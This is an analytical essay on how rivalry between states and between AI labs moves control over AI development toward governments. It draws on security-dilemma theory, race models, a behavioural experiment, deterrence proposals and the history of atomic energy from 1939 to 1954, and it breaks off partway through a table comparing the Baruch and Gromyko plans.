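# How Rivalry Between States and Between AI Labs Leads Them to Tighten Control over AI Development

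## The claim and four kinds of control

Governments have often tightened their control over a technology after a rival did something unexpected with it. They restrict what scientists may publish, or require sellers to get permission before exporting equipment. In artificial intelligence (AI), the rivals include states, above all the United States and China, and AI labs, which are the companies and institutes that build the most capable systems. The claim is that both kinds of rivalry shift control over AI development from researchers to the heads of their labs, and from labs to governments. Whether this makes AI safer is a separate question.

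An AI model is a program whose abilities come from training on large amounts of data. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without going through its developer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its developer usually keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

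Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so a government that wants to slow a rival's AI programme can try to cut off its supply. It usually does this by requiring sellers to get an export licence before they send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad or share them with foreigners. Licensing is much less effective when buyers can get an equivalent product from another country, a situation trade officials call foreign availability. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs.

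### From surprise to control

Spelled out, the claim is a chain of five steps:

1. A rival deploys something that leaders did not foresee.
2. The leaders raise their estimate of the threat.
3. They reach for whatever authority is at hand.
4. Control over research, exports or releases moves to the centre.
5. The rival sees this and does the same.

The rival's response can then surprise the first side and start the sequence again. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) describes nearly a full cycle. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. Chinese developers had to economise on computing power, and the startup DeepSeek produced a model that needed so little of it that commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" for American AI, after the Soviet satellite of 1957. But DeepSeek responded to the controls with better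 engineering, which shows that a rival can respond to tighter control without tightening control itself.

The process can also stop earlier, if leaders notice a rival's progress but don't see it as an emergency. The United States has usually reorganised its security agencies after a shock, as it did after the Second World War and the September 2001 attacks. Bradford and colleagues find no comparable urgency over China's rise, which has been gradual.

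Leaders may also lack the authority to act. American presidents can restrict trade and investment quickly because Congress has already delegated that power to them, but anything that needs several agencies or a new statute takes longer. In the European Union, member states keep most national security powers, so in January 2025 the European Commission could only recommend that governments review European companies' foreign investments in chips and AI. If leaders use the powers they already hold, and those powers concern trade, trade restrictions will tend to arrive before any requirement to test AI models.

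Even a leader with ample authority meets resistance. Nvidia, Intel and AMD earn a great deal from Chinese customers and lobby against restrictions, and American agencies have limited capacity to enforce the rules they write. China has tended to choose reprisals that do little harm at home, such as an antitrust investigation of Nvidia when the company could sell few of its advanced chips there. In mid-2025, Bradford and colleagues expected these constraints to prevent both a truce and an escalating spiral. They also observed that recent presidents of both parties had only tightened the restrictions.

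An AI lab faces fewer checks than a state when it tightens control. Its management already decides who may see the model weights and what staff may publish, so it can respond to a competitor without waiting for a legislature.

### Denial, secrecy, state direction and safety oversight

The word "control" covers four things. Denial keeps a technology, its inputs or its products away from a rival, and the American chip rules of October 2022 are the clearest example in AI. Secrecy is control over what researchers may publish, share or take abroad, as when a lab releases a model but withholds its training method. State direction is government authority over what a developer may build, release or refuse to do, such as a power to order a company to hold back a finished model. Safety oversight consists of tests, audits, inspections and rules meant to stop a technology from doing harm, whoever owns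 it. For example, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which France created in 2025, evaluates models.

A government can have a great deal of one kind of control and very little of another. An official who rules on a chip licence examines the chip and the buyer, not a model, and the rule leaves a domestic lab free to release untested models. Secrecy can even reduce oversight, since outside researchers have trouble checking a model when they don't know how the lab made it. Under state direction, officials with power over releases might stop a dangerous model, or they might release one early because a rival is ahead.

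Some evidence suggests that the kinds of control do not always change together. Zhang, Hu and Galligan (2025), in *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0*, report that governments have softened their regulation of AI since 2024 to favour innovation, and see competition as a cause. While oversight weakened, the United States maintained denial by keeping its chip restrictions in force over roughly the same period.

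Some measures belong to two kinds. A mandatory government test before release is safety oversight if it checks for harm, and it is also state direction if officials can use the result to block the release.

### The security dilemma

The expectation that a rival will respond in kind comes from international relations theory, particularly *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). No authority can enforce promises between states, so each state protects itself, and many of the steps it takes make others less safe. Individuals rarely face this problem, because people can put bars on their windows without making their neighbours less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies, whatever the British intended.

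Two conditions make the dilemma worse. One is that attack is easier than defence. Jervis measures this by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar an opponent spends on attacking forces. If it can spend less than a dollar, each response can be smaller than the move before it, and the competition settles down. If it must spend more, both sides have reason to keep building. If striking first also brings an advantage, a crisis can become a war that neither side wanted.

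The other condition is that offensive and defensive measures look alike. Fixed fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's land. A land-based nuclear missile, by contrast, can serve to retaliate against an attacker or to destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so its owner's purpose is hard to read. Jervis combines the two conditions into four situations:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
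|---|---|---|
| **Measures look alike** | Most dangerous; peaceful states behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be secure |
| **Measures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; defenders get warning | Safest |

Later authors have disputed parts of this scheme. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a defensive advantage makes it harder for a peaceful state to prove its motives, because every state then acquires defensive forces and only large concessions distinguish the peaceful ones. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states' welfare is highest when defence is strong. As attack becomes easier, it falls and then partly recovers.

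Jervis wrote about armies and missiles, and his argument about the security dilemma fits some of the four kinds of control better than others. Safety oversight of a state's own labs is defensive and takes nothing from anyone else. Secrecy fits the dilemma closely, because a government may hide its research only to protect it, while a rival that can't see the research prepares for the worst. Denial fits less well than people tend to assume, because a chip embargo works only if it sets the other side back, whereas in a true security dilemma the harm to the other side is a by-product. A reprisal against an embargo may therefore be plain retaliation rather than the result of a misunderstanding. But defensive and offensive controls are not always easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues describe how China and the United States came to see each other's defensive limits on cross-border data as offensive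 moves, which led to suspicion and reprisals.

How strongly a state reacts also depends on what it stands to lose by waiting. A state with a wide margin of safety can ignore an ambiguous sign, but one whose leaders think a rival's lead would be fatal cannot. Jervis notes that Americans disagreed on this point when they debated whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Inspection helps where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. It relieves immediate fears and warns of later dangers, although it cannot guarantee what a future government will want.

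### The ratchet and the war-built state

Jervis explains why control might rise on both sides, but not why it would stay high after the alarm has passed. The usual reference for that is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economist and historian Robert Higgs explains the growth of the American federal government by a ratchet. Government expands in a war or a depression and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way to its old level. After 1945, for instance, officials quickly removed much of the system of wartime economic controls, but the income tax still raised far more revenue than it had before the war, and Congress passed a new military draft law in 1948.

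Higgs holds that a crisis expands government only if prevailing opinion permits it. During the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18 percent, but President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief because he believed the Constitution left relief to local government and charity.

A ratchet in legal power can also be hard to see in budgets or staff numbers. According to an encyclopedia entry on Econlib, an economics website, the Social Security Act of 1935 extended the federal government's power at once but took two decades to have a major effect on its spending.

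The most awkward objection concerns Sweden. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2014), observes that Sweden stayed out of both world wars, had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, and still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Something other than crisis must explain the size of its government. Similarly, governments might tighten control over AI simply because the models have become more capable and more widely used, even if they had no rivals.

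In *The China Ratchet* (2025), Yonk and Stamm extend Higgs's idea to two countries. In their model, each government's expansion is a crisis for the other, so both grow in turn. They apply the model to relations between the United States and China since the 1970s. Their version connects the ratchet to the last step of the chain.

Older work treats rivalry as the origin of the modern state. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argues that European rulers who made war had to extract money and supplies from their subjects, and built up the apparatus of the state as they did so. In his account, a government runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats it protects people from are imaginary or result from its own actions. That description would fit both sides of a rivalry over AI if each side's controls produced the threat that justified the next round of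 controls.

*Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Wang, 2025) applies the thesis to national AI programmes in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, and concludes that the more strongly a state's elites perceive foreign competition, the more capacity the state builds. The United States, which has officially called China a strategic competitor since 2017, intervenes most forcefully in markets. France names no particular competitor and relies more on regulation. Brazil has no serious rival in its region and has mostly built bodies that gather information and assess risks.

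The pattern is suggestive, but the study is weak evidence on its own. Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened their AI capacities, so the study includes no country that perceived the rivalry and did nothing. It also uses official statements to measure both perceived rivalry and part of capacity, so some agreement between the two is unsurprising. Much of what it counts, such as research funding and training programmes, is not control over developers.

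The Cold War offers a counterexample. As Bradford and colleagues recount, the political scientist Aaron Friedberg found that decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union did not turn the United States into a command economy. Attachment to free markets limited government intervention, and in Friedberg's view that restraint helped the country out-innovate its opponent.

### Four questions for each case

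The same four questions apply to every case, from atomic energy in the 1940s to the 2026 American and Chinese controls on AI models.

The claim requires a surprise, meaning an event that leaders did not foresee and that came before the control. A case counts against the claim if officials had decided on the measure before the event, or if an accident at home prompted it.

An example offered in support of the claim should identify the office that gained authority and which of the four kinds of control it received. New spending without new authority does not support the claim. If a government drops its safety rules to keep up with a rival, that is evidence against the idea that rivalry brings oversight, even if the government tightens its export rules in the same month.

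The causal chain holds only if the rival responded with controls of its own, and not if it invested in its own industry, opened up its research or did nothing. Two governments can react separately to the same advance in technology, so timing alone is weak evidence that one responded to the other. It is much better evidence if a government explicitly cites the other side's measure in its decision.

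If a control is later lifted and returns fully to its earlier level, that counts against a ratchet, though rivalry may still have led to the control. Persistence is not necessarily evidence for a ratchet, because a government may keep a rule long after the rival has stopped mattering if the technology is still dangerous.

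## What models and experiments on technology races predict

Economists and political scientists have studied technology races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of their models are about how much speed a developer gives up to lower the risk of a disaster. The answer depends heavily on what rivals know about each other and on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing the race.

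### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

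A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it has to work out when the second team would try to overtake:

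- To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

The second team holds back as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*, where *s* is the leader's safety level, Δ is its lead and *e* is enmity. So the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity.

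With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4, the highest level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to try to win. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Its payoff would then be almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win.

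The danger in this version comes from teams being close in capability. Two teams that are almost level will drop nearly all their precautions even if both are very capable, while a mediocre team with a long lead can still be careful. Adding teams raises the risk because it shrinks the expected gap between first and second. When μ and enmity are both 1, the formulas give a disaster risk of 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

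### What rivals know about each other

A surprise deployment reveals how capable a rival is, so the effect of information matters a good deal here. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third all capabilities are public. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

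| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A larger μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less, so risk falls in every column. Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when skill matters a lot, but it can be safer when skill matters less and enmity is low.

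The race model then predicts that a leader will cut its precautions if a rival's new AI system shows that the rival is close, and that it can be more careful if the system shows a wide gap. This is only a rough guide to how a leader would react to a real surprise, since each team in the model chooses once and cannot revise its choice.

In the 2013 model, the highest score also always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model of two states, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is called the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and 88 percent when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, this model approaches the one from 2013.

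If luck matters a lot, cutting corners gives a state little advantage, and both states stay fairly safe. Luck also affects whether public information is safer than private information. With capabilities of up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The authors expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field and high near the end of a race. If they are right, the same disclosure could make a race safer early on but more dangerous near its end.

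Their historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. Sputnik fits the model well. American officials had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and when the launch showed them a close rival, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American project. The missile race of the same years is meant to show what happens when a large gap is hidden. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, the US Air Force believed they were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. According to the model, it should then have relaxed, but by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Both examples also concern speed and numbers, and neither includes any measure of the engineers' caution.

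Whether a long lead makes a race safer depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work by the same three researchers as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high, probably because a state with nothing to gain from its rival's success would rather gamble than wait.

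### When restraint pays

In the 2013 model and its 2023 extension, a disaster is never worse than total defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, or AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A state that pauses removes the risk of causing a catastrophe itself but is less likely to win.

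A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs *C*, which can be larger than 1. A fourth quantity, σ, measures uncertainty about the technology and works like luck. Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* be 0.15/σ. The state then prefers to pause:

- if its rival pauses, when *C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − exp(−*B*))*q* − 1;
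- if its rival races, when *C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(exp(*B*) − 1)*q* − 1.

For two equally capable states, *q* is 0.5 and the thresholds are:

| Assumptions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each state wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Total defeat is worth 0 in this row and victory 1, so a *C* of 1.6 means that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. Someone who thinks superintelligence could end civilisation will easily accept a number that high, but a government that mainly fears subordination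 to a rival may not.

Unequal states can end up worse off. If one state leads by 0.2 under the first row's assumptions and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

The case for a moratorium is weaker than the title suggests. In this model a pause is temporary, and when both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely, which neither would under a lasting ban. The 15 percent is an assumption based on expert surveys, and the model doesn't include secret cheating. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but much of their evidence consists of open letters, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. Zhang, Hu and Galligan report that AI regulation has softened since 2024, which suggests the opposite. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which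 campaigns for a prohibition.

Restraint can also come from the threat of a future race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means keeping level with safety research.

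Whether the firms pace or race depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. From a level start, the firms can sustain pacing only if the danger, measured as an average rate of disaster, is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the danger is above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would gain by changing its own choices. Between these limits, both pacing and racing are possible. With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

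Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. If *g* is 0.5, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of work at top speed, and its rival can't respond until the firm already has that lead. So in the middle range of danger, firms keep pacing themselves only if the delay between building and deploying a model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this delay by letting outside evaluators track their internal models.

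This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that information about rivals increases danger, but the two results assume different numbers of choices. Teams that choose once can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while firms that meet repeatedly can use it to punish cheating. The repeated game seems more realistic for frontier labs, which release new models several times a year. It also implies that the possibility of a surprise deployment does harm by itself, because it makes every promise of restraint less credible.

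### An experiment on falling behind

These predictions assume that the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The winner received a prize worth £2.

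Unsafe choices put only the person who made them at risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the treatment. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more. But the researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing the first results, and they recruited a rather different group for it. South Africans made up 67 of its 97 participants, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent treatment.

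In analyses the researchers had not planned, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Among those who had just played Safe and were in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high. The estimate was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of regression the researchers had registered.

The effect named in the title is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant in one of the two full specifications (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For participants who had just played Unsafe, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction.

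The experiment's design limits what it can show about rivalry. Every participant had an opponent, so there is no group racing alone for comparison. The harm also fell only on the winner, whereas a disaster in the formal models hits everyone. Both players saw each other's choices and progress after each round, so neither could surprise the other by deploying. The experiment offers some support for the idea that people copy a rival's carelessness, but little for the idea that falling behind makes them careless.

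### One national project

A government might hope to escape the race by winning it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. This would bring large-scale state direction by moving the leading research from competing companies into one government programme.

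*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would not let an American project to build superintelligence finish. The paper describes a desert compound full of AI chips. Satellites could easily see it, and its staff would include many Chinese nationals. China would have reason to fear the project because the Americans might lose control of a superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms. So China would try to stop it, first by spying and tampering with the training, then by cyberattacks on power and cooling, and as a last resort by bombing the data centre.

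*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, for a situation in which states would sabotage a rival's attempt to monopolize advanced AI. The paper argues that this situation already exists and could keep the peace, because a state that expects sabotage has little reason to try for a monopoly. Moving the computers underground would not help such a state much, since construction would take three to five times as long and insiders could still interfere.

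This kind of deterrence requires each side to know how close the other is to an AI capability it would not tolerate. Nuclear planners could count missiles, but AI improves gradually, and a government that can't tell an ordinary training run from a decisive one may strike too early or too late. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds among the problems without a tidy solution. They also describe several corporate efforts as AI Manhattan Projects already under way, so by their reasoning private labs could become targets too. Sabotage could also set off the conflict it is meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

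Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions usually used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to go to war before the other side gains that advantage. Katzke and Futerman also warn that racing risks losing control of the AI and damaging liberal democracy at home.

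They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too. This corresponds to the middle range of the moratorium model, where the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

Both papers reject a unilateral bid for superintelligence, but they disagree about whether states could trust an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want exactly the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. If inspectors could reliably detect a large training run, much of that objection would no longer apply, though sabotage would also become easier to target.

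### Where secrecy, denial and state direction fit

The models predict fairly clearly that developers take fewer precautions when enmity is high or small advantages decide the race, and more when a disaster would be much worse for them than defeat. Whether a longer lead improves safety depends on how hostile the rivals are. The models predict much less about the other kinds of control, because they mostly assume that the things those controls would change are fixed.

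In the 2013 and 2023 models, capabilities are either hidden or known from the start, and teams do not choose whether to hide them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could keep their knowledge to themselves when publicity is dangerous, but add that this could damage the trust needed for an agreement.

Denying technology to a rival would affect safety by changing the gap between the two sides. In the 2013 model, if an embargo doubled the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity stayed at 0.5, the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. If the embargo also angered the rival enough to raise enmity to 1, safety would stay at 0.4. The net effect depends on how much resentment the embargo causes, which none of the models can be used to estimate.

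These models don't represent state direction of labs, because they treat each team or country as a single decision-maker. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but their result doesn't necessarily support a national project, because it holds enmity constant and merging American labs under military control would almost certainly change Chinese fears. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections and party competition, which their model leaves out, could lead a government to depart from its country's long-term interest. Their model therefore can't predict whether officials who took charge of a lab because they feared a rival would order more tests or an earlier release.

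## Atomic energy, 1939 to 1954

At the start of 1939, physicists published their work on uranium in ordinary journals. By the end of 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union had each given a government body authority over the people, plants and raw materials involved in atomic energy. No government has taken that much control over AI, so atomic energy shows how far centralisation can go and how much of it rivalry can explain.

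### The physicists' own censorship

In December 1938, scientists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split, or fission, releases enough neutrons to cause more fissions, the result is a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted colleagues outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Under his plan, which Weart reconstructs in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would hold them back, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

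Enrico Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to delay publication. Leading British physicists supported the plan. Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused in April 1939. He disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone else would comply. That doubt made the situation partly a trust dilemma, because a laboratory that withheld its results while others published might lose credit for a discovery, and with it the money for further work. Because of an inaccurate American news release, his team also believed that the important facts were already public.

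Joliot's team then published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. According to Weart, that paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Szilard's idea succeeded a year later, as German troops were defeating France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided what to print. The government was not involved. An admiral had told Szilard in April 1940 that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

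At least two of the results they withheld were valuable. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured this absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton had written a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, using the element later named plutonium, though he didn't realise it.

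Secrecy thus came before state control, and before anyone had a weapon. The physicists were responding to a forecast of what Germany might do.

### The Manhattan Project

The American government moved slowly at first. Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), records a first transfer of $6,000 in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects totaling about $300,000, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

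News of German research had surprisingly little effect on the American programme. In April 1940 the government's uranium committee heard that a large part of a research institute in Berlin was working on uranium, but it made no definite recommendation. The programme changed scale because American reviewers and, above all, British scientists judged in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. President Roosevelt agreed to expand the work and limited discussion of general policy to six people, including himself. Officials announced the programme's reorganisation just before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war.

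In 1942 the Army took over the programme, by then known as the Manhattan Project, and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology* how his authority grew. He was first responsible for building factories, then also for scientific research, weapon design, security and intelligence, and finally he helped plan the bombing missions. He divided the project into compartments so that few people knew more than their own part, and he could then win arguments by pointing out what his opponents didn't know.

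The project cost about $1.9 billion. The German programme that had frightened the physicists never got far.

### The Soviet Special Committee

American secrecy unintentionally gave the Soviet Union a clue that a bomb was being built. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to a profile on the website Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. On 28 September 1942 Stalin's war cabinet, the State Committee of Defence, issued the decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, which ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research and report on whether a bomb was possible. Besides Flerov's letter, the government had warnings from reports that Soviet intelligence was collecting from abroad.

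Stalin therefore knew about the American project before the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The bombing gave him proof that the weapon worked and that the Americans would use it. Two weeks later the war cabinet, or State Defense Committee (1945), created a Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the security services. Beria's committee gained authority over:

- all research on the use of uranium for atomic energy;
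- uranium mines at home and abroad;
- the factories that would produce an atomic bomb;
- foreign intelligence on the subject.

It had its own account at the State Bank. No other organisation could interfere in the work or even ask about it without special permission. The edict made no provision for the safety of workers or the public.

Of the events in this episode, Stalin's edict most closely fits the pattern in which surprise leads a state to tighten control. The event, the date and the office that gained power are all clear. But Stalin was responding to an American weapon, and the United States had not yet written its peacetime controls. The Soviet state also already owned the country's industry, so the edict took authority from scientists and ministries, not private owners, and gave it to a security chief.

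### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, Congress had to decide who would take over the Manhattan Project. A bill the military favoured appeared in October 1945, and a rival bill for civilian control followed in December. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which President Truman signed on 1 August, created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, advised by a committee of military officers.

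The commission came to own all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could sustain a chain reaction. It also owned every plant able to make enough of this material for a bomb. Private companies could work only as its contractors or licensees. The Act revoked patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making their fuel, and offered the owners compensation.

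The act's secrecy rules went further still. "Restricted data" covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. A scientist's discovery could therefore be secret from the moment it was made. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could be executed. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate the loyalty of new staff.

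The Act provided for some safety oversight, but it gave that job to the same commission that made the bombs. The commission could inspect contractors, and it had to take back material from users who ignored its health standards.

The controls applied to allies as well as rivals. Britain had contributed scientists and early research to the wartime project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to keep cooperating. Zaidi and Dafoe note that most American policymakers, including Truman, did not know of this agreement, and that Truman ignored it when he found out. The new Act banned exchanges with other nations, even on industrial uses. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

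Congress could lift the ban by declaring that effective international safeguards existed, and a later treaty would override any part of the Act that conflicted with it. But both depended on talks that were already going badly.

After the war, science in general became more open again, while atomic energy got its own permanent system of secrecy. In April 1946, an Army statement proposed releasing research withheld from publication during the war, wherever this would not endanger national security (APS News, 2024).

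### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed to put atomic energy under international control. Its report, named after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal but drafted largely by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, was based on the view that inspectors alone could not stop a state from cheating. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, which it would spread among several countries so that no one country would be left far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the committee hoped, wrongly, would be hard to turn into bombs.

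Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch made the committee's plan stricter on violators and more favorable to private mining companies. On 14 June he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan.

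| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | States reveal their raw materials | States ban atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up at a late stage | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Dangerous activities** | An international authority owns or manages them | States keep them, and a committee monitors compliance |
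| **Punishment** | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each state punishes violations under its own laws |
| **Security Council veto** | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies |

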